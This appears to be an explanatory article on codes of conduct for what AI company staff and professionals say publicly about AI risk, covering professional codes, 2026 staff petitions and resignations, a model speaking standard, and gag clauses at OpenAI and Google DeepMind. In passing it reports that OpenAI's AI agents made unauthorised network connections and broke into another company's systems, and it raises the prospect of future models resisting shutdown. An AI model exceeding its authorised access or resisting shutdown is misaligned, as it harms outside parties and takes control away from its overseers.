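# Codes of conduct for what AI staff and professionals say publicly about risk

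## Who sets rules for what AI staff say about risk

People who build AI models often talk in public about how dangerous those models are, in posts on X, interviews, open letters and research papers. Some warn and others reassure, and the organisations they belong to can write rules about both and punish people who break them. When a company, profession or industry sets and enforces such rules itself, without a legal duty to do so, this is usually called self-regulation. A code of conduct is a written set of these rules. A public statement on risk here means anything a person says outside the organisation about the danger of one model or of AI in general, whether they think the danger is large or small.

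Codes for people differ from codes for AI models, such as the draft that Microsoft AI published on 14 September 2026. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the draft's four constraints, which apply to the software, not the staff. One is that a model must never resist correction or shutdown.

### Employers, professional bodies and trade associations

A code has little force unless somebody can penalize people who break it. The available penalties depend on who wrote the code, and can range from a private warning to dismissal.

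Employers can take the most away from AI staff. The most important employers here are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, which legislators usually identify by the computing power used to train them. A researcher dismissed by one of these companies loses their salary, access to the models and often shares they do not yet fully own. Contracts can also restrict what staff say, sometimes after they leave. A confidentiality agreement bars them from revealing the employer's non-public information, and a non-disparagement clause bars them from criticising the employer. Whatever the contract says, the law shields some reports of wrongdoing or danger, known as protected disclosures, from punishment.

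AI companies may hesitate to use this power against their most sought-after researchers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes pay packages for them in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and loose policies that let them post about the AI race and disparage rival companies more or less as they please. A company that dismissed one of them would lose that person to a competitor. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that if a dozen top researchers threatened to walk out, the company would want to negotiate even if no law required it to. That is probably true, but a policy analyst or a newly hired engineer at the same company has far less bargaining power. Curi also reports a limit to companies' tolerance. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

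A professional body is an association of people in an occupation. Two that matter in AI are the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), whose website lists a fellows programme, a senior member status and many prizes for papers and careers. Such a body can damage a person's professional standing by expelling them, taking back an honour or closing its journals and conferences to them. This would seriously hurt an academic who needs conference papers to get a permanent post, but would not affect an engineer who never joined. A doctor who loses a licence may no longer practise, but nobody needs a licence to train an AI model, so expulsion from the ACM does not stop anyone from working.

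Trade associations, such as the Frontier Model Forum, which frontier developers set up, have companies as members. The only penalty they can impose is to expel a company, which would lose any influence and shared information that came with membership. They cannot directly discipline an individual researcher. For a trade association to set a common rule on what staff may say, each member company would have to write the rule into its own contracts or handbook and enforce it.

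A stronger model is FINRA, the private body that oversees stockbrokers in the United States. AI companies have proposed a similar watchdog, according to Ghaffary (2026) in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*. FINRA can bar an individual from the trade, but only because federal law requires brokers to belong to such a body, so it is not self-regulation in the strict sense. The companies want their watchdog to vet AI models, not what people say about them.

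### What a code is supposed to prevent

Drafters may have three quite different harms in mind, and a rule against one can make another worse.

Unfounded alarm, meaning a warning that the speaker has no good grounds for, can frighten people needlessly and push legislators into passing bad laws. Ghaffary writes that critics have often responded to the industry's dire predictions by saying that technology leaders are advertising how powerful their products are or seeking regulation that suits them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has put a 25 per cent chance on things going "really, really badly", and Elon Musk has put the chance of humanity's destruction as high as 20 per cent. A code that bound only junior staff would not cover the speakers with the largest audiences.

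Unfounded reassurance gets fewer complaints, perhaps because it sounds responsible. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their press statements and then express fear in private. Common Dreams reproduced his thread in *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*. This is his own account of private conversations, and he had just resigned in protest. A New York Times report that ran in The Irish Times, based on accounts from a dozen employees at several companies, gives it some support by quoting an Anthropic worker who told colleagues that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying". The quote is evidence of what staff think, but it does not settle what the executives believe.

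Another problem is silence about a known danger. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that in June 2024, 13 people, including current and former employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published a letter asking AI companies to lift nondisclosure agreements and let workers raise concerns anonymously. They argued that because governments regulated AI only loosely, insiders had to hold the companies to account, and could not do so while bound by nondisclosure agreements. A code can protect this speech by promising no retaliation, meaning no adverse treatment of someone for having raised a concern, on condition that the person spoke in good faith. In codes of this kind, good faith means a reasonable belief that the concern is true, so a person can be wrong and still be protected.

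A duty to speak up about "known" dangers does not cover those that staff have yet to recognise, though. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorised network traffic from the company's AI agents in May 2026 but did not grasp what it meant until an audit in July. By then, the agents had broken into another company's systems. The duty would not have helped in May because nobody yet knew there was a danger.

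Preventing one of these harms can also cause another. If a company punishes staff for raising alarm, some will keep quiet about things they may lawfully say, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the New York Times that people in the field had long kept quiet because they "were very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist". Leahy is an advocate, but the fear he describes is of what colleagues and the public will think, and people can feel it without any written rule. So the absence of a code does not leave people free to speak, and a code that plainly stated what staff may say could make them freer.

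### How the question became pressing in 2026

Staff at technology companies had organised before. Andrias, in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, recalls that Google employees campaigned in 2018 against a Pentagon drone-footage project until the company decided not to renew the contract, and notes that Google DeepMind's staff in Britain decided to unionise in May 2026, partly over military uses of AI. Those disputes were about what a company did with its technology and for whom, whereas the argument in July was about whether the technology was safe to build at its present speed.

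In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later, on 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies released a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of a real risk that capabilities will grow faster than anyone can understand or control once AI systems do much of the research on their successors. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing that development. They did not ask for a pause, as Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* points out. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the effort, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

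The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter had 1,224 signatures a day after its release. Using staff numbers from LinkedIn, he calculated that the signatories made up about 4 per cent of the workforce at the main companies, and 1.9 per cent at Google and DeepMind. The share was much higher among the best-known researchers. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

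The petition is an easy case for someone drafting a code. Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* reports that Anthropic posted in support of it. OpenAI published a sympathetic reply, so neither employer had a reason to object. Mowshowitz credits the drafting, because the organisers left out any explicit account of how bad things could get, which let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Those who wanted to say more added comments beneath a notice that they wrote in a personal capacity. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", which is much stronger than anything in the petition. Yet at an early count of 1,134 signatures, 267 were anonymous. Some of those people may simply value their privacy, but they withheld their names even from a mild statement that Anthropic's chief executive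 had signed under his own name.

Coxon's resignation was a harder case. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving, that neither company was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He called for the American companies to agree on a slower pace and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do. He had moved to Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety and still thought its efforts were earnest, but he objected that no company could build such AI responsibly without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown.

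Huamani (2026) wrote in *Gambling with our lives* that the little-known researcher's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Ghaffary says that users viewed them more than 100 million times, which is a smaller claim because one person can view a post several times. Members of Congress from both parties responded within days, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development.

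Because Coxon had already resigned, Anthropic could have bound him only through contract terms that outlast the job. His former colleague Evan Hubinger is a more awkward example because he spoke up and stayed. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. He also put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. In one day he had given a personal forecast, a criticism of his employer and something close to inside information about its plans. A drafter would want a separate rule for each, but many codes would cover all three with a ban on unauthorised comment.

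That week, Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down. On Saturday, 12 September, Amodei published a long essay making the same argument, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly agreed with it. A rule that staff must keep to the company's line would have barred Steele from stating a view that her own chief executive soon endorsed.

On 10 September Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which wants stronger safeguards and aims to help workers hold a company to its safety commitments. Astral Codex Ten says the group already supports interested employees and is looking into other forms of organisation, including a formal trade union, which the blog describes as unlikely. Under US labour law, two or more workers who act together over their working conditions already have some protection against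 dismissal. The blog argues that many safety questions, such as the staffing of safety teams or protection for whistleblowers, are also questions about working conditions. The protection does not cover safety issues with no link to the workplace, where staff can rely only on being hard to replace.

People disagree about whether such pressure changes what companies do. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin argues that it does, because companies fear their own staff will decide they are working for the bad guys, which would make it harder to hire and keep people. Curi gives an example that fits: OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned donation of $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company welcomes internal debate but bases its policy positions on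 what it sees in its own technology. Both accounts could be true. If Wiblin is even partly right, a code on public statements also determines how much influence staff have over their employer, and the employer usually writes the code.

### What a drafter has to decide

The early decisions limit the later ones, so the order matters.

1. What makes a public statement on risk acceptable? The test could look at the speaker's evidence, at how much confidence they express, or at whether they seem to speak for the organisation.
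2. Which statements may an employer restrict, which should it promise to leave alone, and what still applies after someone has left?
3. Where does the law override the code, so that a rule is void or enforcing it is itself an offence?
4. When an employer suspects that someone has told outsiders too much, who investigates, and how much proof does a dismissal need?
5. If the code belongs to a professional body, who may complain, who hears the case, and which penalties can the body actually carry out?
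6. Would the state do any of this better, or would it do more damage to speech?
7. How can the people who run the code keep it from serving the company's sales, share price or lobbying?
8. What would count as evidence that the code works, given that successful intimidation and a lack of anything to report both look like silence?

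## Setting the standard for a public statement on risk

Several professional codes already cover what engineers and computing staff say about danger. Their drafters were thinking more about reporting a fault to the right person than about posting on X, and did not have forecasts of human extinction in mind. Together, the codes contain nearly everything a standard for AI staff needs, along with some clauses it should leave out.

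### The duty to warn

In principle 1.2, on avoiding harm, ACM (2018) requires members to report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm" and says they may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. It also cautions that "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful", so members should first "carefully assess relevant aspects of the situation".

"Capricious" describes how someone reached a view. "Misguided" is a worse word for a rule because it also fits someone who assessed the risk carefully and turned out to be wrong. On a fair reading, only the failure to assess first is a breach, since the rest of the sentence only describes consequences, but a nervous member may not read it that way. An earlier ACM code applied the caution to careless reports of violations. The 2018 code applies it to reports of risks, which gives members more reason to hesitate,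 even though it also lowers the threshold for reporting from serious damage to any harm.

AAAI adapted its code from ACM's and kept the paragraph, changing "computing professional" to "AI professional". The Association for Information Systems (AIS) also kept it but left "computing professional" unchanged. The caution therefore appears in three codes, but two of them copied it from ACM's, so it should not count as three professions agreeing.

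Other bodies' codes do without the word "misguided". Members of IEEE, the worldwide engineering association, promise "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". The IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics*, which a joint task force with ACM wrote for software engineers in 1999, has the best wording. It requires engineers to disclose any actual or potential danger that they "reasonably believe" to be associated with software. This good-faith test avoids the problem with "misguided".

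None of these duties covers warnings to the public. ACM members report to "appropriate parties", and software engineers to "appropriate persons or authorities". Under ACM's principle 1.7, a member may disclose confidential information that is evidence of a breach of the law, of an organisation's rules or of the code itself, but only to "appropriate authorities". A researcher who warns the public has therefore not fulfilled any duty to report, but has not necessarily broken one either. That leaves the codes' rules on honesty as the standard for judging the warning.

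### What the codes require of things said in public

NSPE, the US National Society of Professional Engineers, has the strictest rules. Its members may issue public statements "only in an objective and truthful manner". They must include all relevant information in their professional reports, statements and testimony, date them, and avoid "omitting a material fact". ACM is more lenient. It prohibits "deliberately false or misleading claims", and its principle 2.5 adds a responsibility to give "objective, credible evaluations" to employers, users and the public, among others.

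The code of conduct of BCS, the British professional body for IT, has no general rule on public statements (BCS, 2022). It forbids members to "misrepresent or withhold information on the performance of products", but exempts anyone lawfully bound to confidentiality. An AI researcher who knows something worrying about an unreleased model has almost certainly signed a confidentiality agreement, so the exemption covers most of the cases that matter here.

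It is harder to set a standard for speculation. Under clause 6.07 of the IEEE Computer Society code, software engineers must avoid claims about their own software that might reasonably seem "speculative, vacuous, deceptive, misleading, or doubtful". This is sensible for payroll software, but taken literally it would bar an AI engineer from saying that the next model might escape its makers' control, or that it would cure cancer. The clause is also hard to reconcile with ACM's principle 2.5, under which systems whose future risks "cannot be reliably predicted" need frequent reassessment or should stay undeployed. People can hardly reassess an unpredictable risk without some speculation. The clause's rule against "vacuous" claims is more useful, as the test of a corporate reassurance below will show.

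IEEE's wording, "honest and realistic in stating claims or estimates based on available data", works better, although it gives little help where data are scarce. Clause 3.09 of the software engineering code also requires engineers to attach "an uncertainty assessment" to their estimates of cost, schedule and quality. A drafter could extend this requirement to estimates of danger without changing the principle.

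NSPE allows engineers to express technical opinions publicly if these are "founded upon knowledge of the facts and competence in the subject matter". Its ethics board applied this rule in *Social Media Criticism*, a case about an engineer, T, with a large following. T looked over a bridge design at a public meeting, thought it unsafe and posted a video saying that "any competent engineer" would know better. The board found against T on several grounds. Nobody knew whether T was a bridge engineer, and an informal look at a public meeting did not amount to knowledge of the facts. The language was mocking, and T should have gone to the design firm and then, if necessary, to the authorities. The board added that T's method would have broken the code even if the bridge was unsafe.

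One member dissented because nothing showed that T was speaking as anything other than a member of the public. He added that a letter to a newspaper making the same criticisms would probably have been given the benefit of the doubt. The dissent is right about that inconsistency. The majority's position on the basis of the claim is stronger, and that is the part of the opinion that carries over to AI. The order of reporting carries over less well. An engineer who finds a flaw in a bridge can tell the design firm, which may not know of it, and a regulator who can close the road. A researcher who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast has no equivalent regulator to go to, and the employer has usually heard the argument already.

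The board's older cases show how far it will regulate tone. In one, engineering academics petitioned officials to unseal the records of a fatal bridge collapse. The board decided that the petition was ethical, but that calling the decision to seal the records "a brazen violation of engineering ethics" was not. In another, a society president had published an accusation of bad faith against his counterpart, and the board excused it as something said in the heat of the dispute. It is difficult to draw from these two decisions a rule that a member could follow in advance.

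In an opinion about an expert witness, NSPE repeated its earlier view that there may be "honest differences of opinion among equally qualified engineers" about known facts, and that departing from conventional wisdom is not unethical. It faulted the engineer who had accused the witness of bias without offering any support. The same standard would apply to anyone who dismisses an AI researcher's warning as marketing, because that is a claim about the researcher's motives and needs grounds.

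ACM members "should not speak on behalf of an organization unless authorized", and AAAI members are under the same rule. AIS and BCS each narrowed the rule to statements made on their own behalf, which leaves employers to write their own rules. NSPE members may not issue technical statements "inspired or paid for by interested parties" unless they first name those parties and reveal any interest of their own. The ethics board applied this idea to an engineer whom a newspaper had hired to inspect a bridge, and held that she had to make the paper print that it had paid her. The clause doesn't cover an engineer who owns shares in a frontier AI developer and posts that fears about AI are silly, because no one prompted or paid for the post.

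IEEE members undertake "to acknowledge and correct errors", and NSPE members undertake to acknowledge theirs. Under ACM's principle 2.7, on public understanding, members should "respectfully address inaccurate or misleading information" given by others.

A code on risk should not include a clause that protects the profession's reputation. BCS members must not do anything that "could bring the profession into disrepute", and the BCS website introduces this part of the code by describing members as ambassadors who "help promote" the tech profession "positively to the world". A true warning that the profession is building something lethal would, and should, damage its reputation. The 2006 BCS code went further by barring members from making public statements in a professional capacity unless they were properly qualified and, where appropriate, authorised. It also described an opinion that later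 proved ill founded as a disservice to the profession. The current code has dropped both provisions, and drafters should not bring them back.

### Warning under uncertainty

The codes above mostly assume that an expert can inspect the hazard directly, as an engineer inspects a bridge. Volcanologists work in conditions closer to those AI professionals face, because the signs are ambiguous, a missed eruption can kill thousands and a false alarm can empty towns for months. On Guadeloupe in 1976, the authorities evacuated more than 70,000 people from around the volcano La Soufrière while prominent French scientists contradicted one another in public. The large eruption that some of them feared did not happen.

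In 1999 the volcanologists' international association, IAVCEI, published *Professional Conduct of Scientists During Volcanic Crises* in response to friction between scientists in emergencies. Teams had not shared data, visiting experts had interfered with the work of local ones, and rival forecasts had reached the press, leaving officials and residents unsure whom to believe. The paper mainly advised scientists to argue among themselves and then address the public with a single voice. IAVCEI's revised guidelines, published in 2016, said more about the division of responsibility, in which scientists assess the hazard and civil authorities decide how to respond.

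The single voice does not transfer to AI. It makes sense where one observatory has the instruments and a public mandate, and where officials need an answer the same day. The closest equivalent for an AI model is the company that built it, which also sells it, so a single voice would in practice be the company's. It would also hide how far experts disagree, which in AI is one of the main things the public needs to know. The separation of hazard from response does transfer. Coxon's resignation posts both described a danger and called for a possible ban. Rules about evidence and competence fit the description, but the call for a ban is a political opinion, which anybody may hold, and a code should not restrict it.

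Members of the International Scientific Panel on AI, an independent body created in 2025 to inform the UN's deliberations, debated how to speak about AI risk on 21 September 2026, at an event in New York held alongside the UN General Assembly. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that a journalist asked about recent statements such as Coxon's. Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, replied that scientists should work out what they know and do not know, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel peace laureate, complained that people had long talked about AI risk as either the end of everything or nothing much.

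Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, made the most useful distinction for a drafter, between what scientists know about AI risks and what can only be "plausibly extrapolated" from the evidence, where experts still disagree. He wanted the extrapolations made public too, and asked for a rational discussion that included the uncertainty and the severity of the risks. He objected to shouting because other people can shout back.

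Avoiding apocalyptic language is good advice but would make a bad rule. Somebody who believes that AI may kill everyone cannot say so more calmly without changing the meaning. A rule on tone would restrict almost entirely people who warn of danger, because reassurance is calm by nature. Bengio's distinction between what is known and what is extrapolated applies equally to warnings and reassurances. It is known that OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems this summer. The claim that more capable models would resist being shut down is an extrapolation, and so is the claim that today's safeguards will hold for them.

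### A model standard

These clauses take the best of the existing texts and leave out loyalty and tone. They are for individuals, whether they warn or reassure.

1. Do not state as fact something you know to be false or have made no effort to check, and do not omit a fact that would reverse the impression you give.
2. Do not claim expertise that you lack.
3. Make clear whether you are reporting evidence, extrapolating from it or giving a personal judgement, and how sure you are. If someone asks for your grounds, give them or explain what prevents you.
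4. Speak for an organisation only with its authority. Otherwise make clear that the view is your own.
5. Disclose any job, shareholding, funding or cause that a listener would reasonably want to know about.
6. If you learn that a factual statement of yours was wrong, correct it as publicly as you made it. A forecast made with reasonable grounds is not an error merely because the event did not happen.

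Each of these will cost some speech that the public would have been better off hearing.

The truth clause places little burden on speakers as long as it covers only factual accuracy and misleading omissions. NSPE's requirement to include *all* relevant information suits an engineer's report. Applied to a post on X or an answer to a reporter, it would make nearly every short statement a breach, and cautious people would stop making short statements.

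A competence requirement could do far more harm. If the clause required speakers to be qualified, as the 2006 BCS code did, people would dispute who is qualified to discuss human extinction. Machine learning researchers know how models work, but the forecast also depends on politics, military affairs and biology, and nobody has expertise in all of them. An employer could use such a clause to silence policy analysts and engineers alike. The model clause instead follows ACM's principle 1.3, which requires members to be honest about their qualifications. Junior employees can still speak if they are open about their position.

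People whose evidence is confidential will find it hard to state the basis for their claims, and they often have the most to tell. The third clause therefore accepts an explanation in place of the evidence, such as "I am relying on internal work that I cannot describe". Listeners will and should give such a claim less weight, but it is better than silence. The clause also means that fewer people will share a post, because qualifications make it longer and duller.

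Staff can easily add a line saying that a view is personal. But if a rule against speaking for the company uses the word "authority", an employer may stretch it to mean that staff need permission to speak at all. The line also will not work for everyone. People will take a chief executive's opinion about the company's technology as the company's view, even if it is labelled personal.

The clause on interests is hardest on anonymous speakers, because naming an employer and a shareholding can identify someone on a small team. Anonymous speakers should be able to disclose only the kind of interest, such as "I work for a frontier developer and own shares in it". A critic raising money for a campaign has the same duty to disclose. The question of how much such interests distort people's judgement belongs with the protections against commercial pressure.

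People will avoid correcting themselves if an admission can be used as evidence in a complaint against them. A drafter can make this less likely by adding that a prompt correction closes the matter unless the original falsehood was deliberate.

### Three statements tested

Suppose a safety researcher posts from a personal account, "There is a 10 per cent chance that AI will drive humanity extinct within ten years." A spokesperson for the researcher's employer says, "Our models are safe and we take risk extremely seriously." A reporter calls a second employee, who declines to comment.

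| Clause | The warning | The reassurance | The refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Passes if it is what the researcher really thinks | Too vague to be true or false | Nothing to test |
| Competence | Passes, since the post claims no special expertise | Depends on who approved the wording | Nothing to test |
| Basis and uncertainty | Fails: a bare number with no grounds | Fails: no evidence and no doubt | Passes |
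| Capacity | Passes if the account or the post makes clear that the view is personal | Passes, as an official statement | Passes |
| Interest | Fails if the researcher owns shares or funds a campaign and hides it | Passes, because the company's interest is obvious | Nothing to test |
| Correction | No duty arises if ten years pass safely | Arises as soon as an incident contradicts it | Fails only if the employee has left an earlier false statement standing |

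Neither the warning nor the reassurance adequately explains its basis, but the warning is easier to fix. The researcher could add: "This is my own judgement, not the output of a model. I could defend anything from 3 to 30 per cent. My estimate rests mainly on how poorly we can check what these systems are trying to do. I work for an AI developer and own shares in it." This takes a minute to write and can go in a reply if the number has to stand alone in the original post.

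To fix the reassurance, somebody has to decide what "safe" means. An acceptable version might read: "In tests that we finished in June, the model completed none of the 40 long hacking tasks we set it. We did not test it with outside tools." (The figures are invented.) A company that cannot write something this specific may lack the evidence for its reassurance. The original is vacuous, to use the term in the software engineers' code, though it would probably never attract a complaint.

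BCS's code covers "the conduct of the individual", not the ethics of the employer, and NSPE similarly notes that "real persons" provide professional services and set company policy. An unsigned press statement doesn't identify the individual responsible for it. An employer that adopts the model standard should therefore record who approved each official statement about risk, so that the third and sixth clauses apply to that person.

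A code should nearly always allow an employee to refuse to comment. BCS's rule against withholding information concerns the performance of products, and NSPE's rule on omissions concerns things left out of a statement, so neither creates a duty to answer a reporter. A code on public statements shouldn't create one either, since a forced comment from a frightened employee is of little use. The exception is when an employee's earlier statement needs correcting. If the second employee had told the same reporter in May that the company's agents could not reach outside systems, and learned in July that they had, "no comment" would leave a false statement uncorrected. If confidentiality prevents a full correction, the employee can still tell the reporter not to rely on the earlier answer, and the company, which can release the facts, should do so.

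### Why a code cannot police the number

None of the six clauses covers whether 10 per cent is right. That would be hard to judge, because almost nothing that happens afterwards will show who was right. Many people would still like a code to cover it, and the figure is not unusual, since Hubinger's was slightly higher.

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 1 per cent, another puts it at 10 per cent, and a disciplinary panel initially thinks each is equally likely to be nearer the truth. If humanity survives the ten years, the first forecaster will have given that outcome a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.90, so the evidence favours the first by 1.1 to 1. The panel should then be about 52 per cent confident in the 1 per cent forecast, which is no ground for punishing either forecaster.

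Waiting for more evidence does not help much. To reach odds of 20 to 1, the panel would need 32 independent quiet decades, because 1.1 multiplied by itself 32 times is about 21. Checking every year would not speed this up. If the danger is spread evenly over the decade, five quiet years favour the lower forecast by only about 1.05 to 1. Weather forecasters avoid this problem because they forecast every day. Over a hundred days, a 10 per cent chance of rain should mean about ten wet days and a 1 per cent chance about one, so a bad forecaster is soon easy to identify.

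If the disaster did happen, the odds would favour the higher forecast by 10 to 1, but after extinction no panel would exist to consider the case. A rule that judged forecasts by their outcomes would therefore always be biased against people who warned, because each year without a disaster would count slightly against them and never against people who reassured. If the true chance were 10 per cent, a forecaster who said so would still look mistaken nine times out of ten, and under the old BCS guidance on opinions that prove ill founded would have done the profession a disservice.

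Suppose one person gives a 99 per cent chance of human extinction by 2030 and another gives 1 per cent. If humanity survives past 2030, that outcome favours the second forecast by 99 to 1. It would be strong evidence of the first forecaster's bad judgement, and people could reasonably stop listening to them. It would not prove misconduct unless the forecaster had misdescribed their grounds. A statement that AI "could" kill everyone is compatible with almost any probability, so no outcome counts against it. This is a reason for a code to encourage numbers, even though it cannot grade them.

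A panel can check where a speaker's probability estimate came from and whether it is consistent with their other estimates. If the speaker attributes the figure to a survey, the panel can check whether the survey exists. A 10 per cent chance within ten years is inconsistent with a 5 per cent chance of the same event within twenty, since the longer period includes the shorter. A speaker who tells the public 1 per cent and colleagues 20 per cent has broken the truth clause, and Coxon's complaint about executives was of roughly this kind. But proving it would usually mean reading private messages, and a code that had employers search staff messages to check their sincerity would silence far more people than it caught. Panels should consider only what people have published or volunteered.

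Speakers who want to be believed can publish forecasts of nearer events alongside the distant one, though no code should compel them to. They might forecast whether a developer will report another break-in by its own models within twelve months, or whether a safety test will still be reliable by next summer. After thirty or forty such forecasts, listeners would have some idea how much to trust the 10 per cent.

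## Writing an employer's rules on speaking out

An AI researcher can meet every clause of the model standard and still lose their job, because the employer's documents determine which subjects they may discuss publicly. A company may have a confidentiality agreement, a non-disparagement clause, rules on reporters and social media, a pre-publication review of research papers and a policy on raising concerns, often written by different departments in different years. A researcher who wants to post something has to comply with all of them, so one sentence in an old contract can cancel a freedom promised in a new policy. A drafter should collect all these documents, including any that staff sign only when they leave, before writing new rules.

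### What staff must keep secret

Frontier developers have good reason to keep some information secret. Someone who copied a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, would have the model itself. Competitors would pay a great deal for training methods, and an attacker could use the details of an unfixed security flaw. In a statement published with its policy on raising concerns, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes between raising a concern and revealing a trade secret. It cites the importance of its technology to US national security, and its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in a protected disclosure. Even Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, which argues for protecting whistleblowers, accepts that executives are right to fear letting staff release trade secrets at will in the name of whistleblowing.

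All this justifies secrecy about particular kinds of information. It does not justify a ban on revealing anything non-public, which would also cover the news that a safety team has lost half its staff. The argument for the broad wording is that nobody can list every secret in advance, and staff will argue about whatever the list omits. The argument against it is that staff cannot tell what they may say, and the cautious ones will say nothing. A drafter can keep the broad definition and add that it never covers:

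- a person's own opinion of how dangerous AI, or the company's models, are;
- the fact that staff disagree about a risk;
- whether the company has kept a safety commitment that it published;
- the statement "I am relying on internal work that I cannot describe".

Company lawyers will resist the third exclusion most, since an employee's statement that the company broke a promise could end up in a lawsuit. But the company made that promise to the public, and outsiders often have no other way to learn whether it was kept. For cases the exclusions miss, a drafter can ask whether the information would help a competitor build something or an attacker break something. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had no plan yet would pass this test, because it may have embarrassed the company but gave competitors nothing to copy.

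Some secrets also become less sensitive with time. A confidentiality term of a few years would protect most training methods, while weights and users' data need protection for as long as they exist. An agreement that covers everything forever is easier to write, but it leaves a researcher who retired ten years ago unsure whether they may describe an obsolete model.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

A non-disparagement clause goes further than a confidentiality agreement because it covers criticism based entirely on public facts. The best-known example in AI came to light through Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years and resigned in April 2024. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, describes the case in detail in *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

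On 11 May, in a comment on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo confirmed that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left. This put at risk vested shares, which he had already earned, worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. News outlets later estimated the shares' value at $1.7 million to $2 million. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining, but he wanted to remain free to criticise the company.

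Six days later Kelsey Piper of Vox published an investigation of the exit agreements. Departing employees who signed permanently gave up the right to criticise OpenAI in public or to do anything that might lose it money or damage its reputation. They also promised not to reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, risked losing their vested shares. OpenAI seems to have used such terms since 2017, but outsiders did not know how restrictive they were until Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign anything when he left, described them.

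The next day Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would not cancel anyone's vested shares. He apologised and said he had not known that the agreements contained such a provision, but Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved it. OpenAI told past and current employees in a memo that it had never cancelled vested shares and never would, whether or not someone had signed. It promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreements and to release former employees from existing ones, unless the company had also agreed not to criticise the employee.

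According to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites, more than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements. Five have disclosed that OpenAI released them. This is weak evidence about the rest, because someone who was released but had nothing to say about OpenAI would have no reason to announce it. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements broke federal whistleblower law. Nobody has disclosed whether the SEC acted.

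OpenAI says it still restricts what people may reveal but no longer generally forbids criticism. It described its contracts in answers to *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. OpenAI wrote that its confidentiality clauses could affect some public disclosures but exempt reports made internally or to regulators, and that only individual mutual agreements still contain non-disparagement terms.

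### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

Some Google DeepMind staff in London had a similar clause in their contracts and noticed it only in autumn 2026. On 21 October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's growing work with the US and Israeli militaries. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* quotes her saying that in principle she was "not allowed to criticise Google for the duration of my life". That day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had quit earlier in the month, also over military work, posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and had no exemption for protected disclosures. He has said that he raised the matter in a formal protected disclosure in September and nothing changed.

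Colleagues then checked their own contracts. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, and some posted an emoji that read "1984". The Washington Post reviewed a contract and interviewed two current employees, who asked for anonymity because they feared the company's reaction. According to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, one of them told the newspaper that people often have no other way to find out about the technology's harms.

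Google responded on Friday 30 October, when an executive told staff internally that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently updated its terms for new hires and removed the part of the clause that applies after they leave. Existing contracts kept the lifetime wording, and new hires still may not criticise Google while they work there. Google did not say whether it would amend the old contracts, as the employees want, and it appears to have announced nothing further since.

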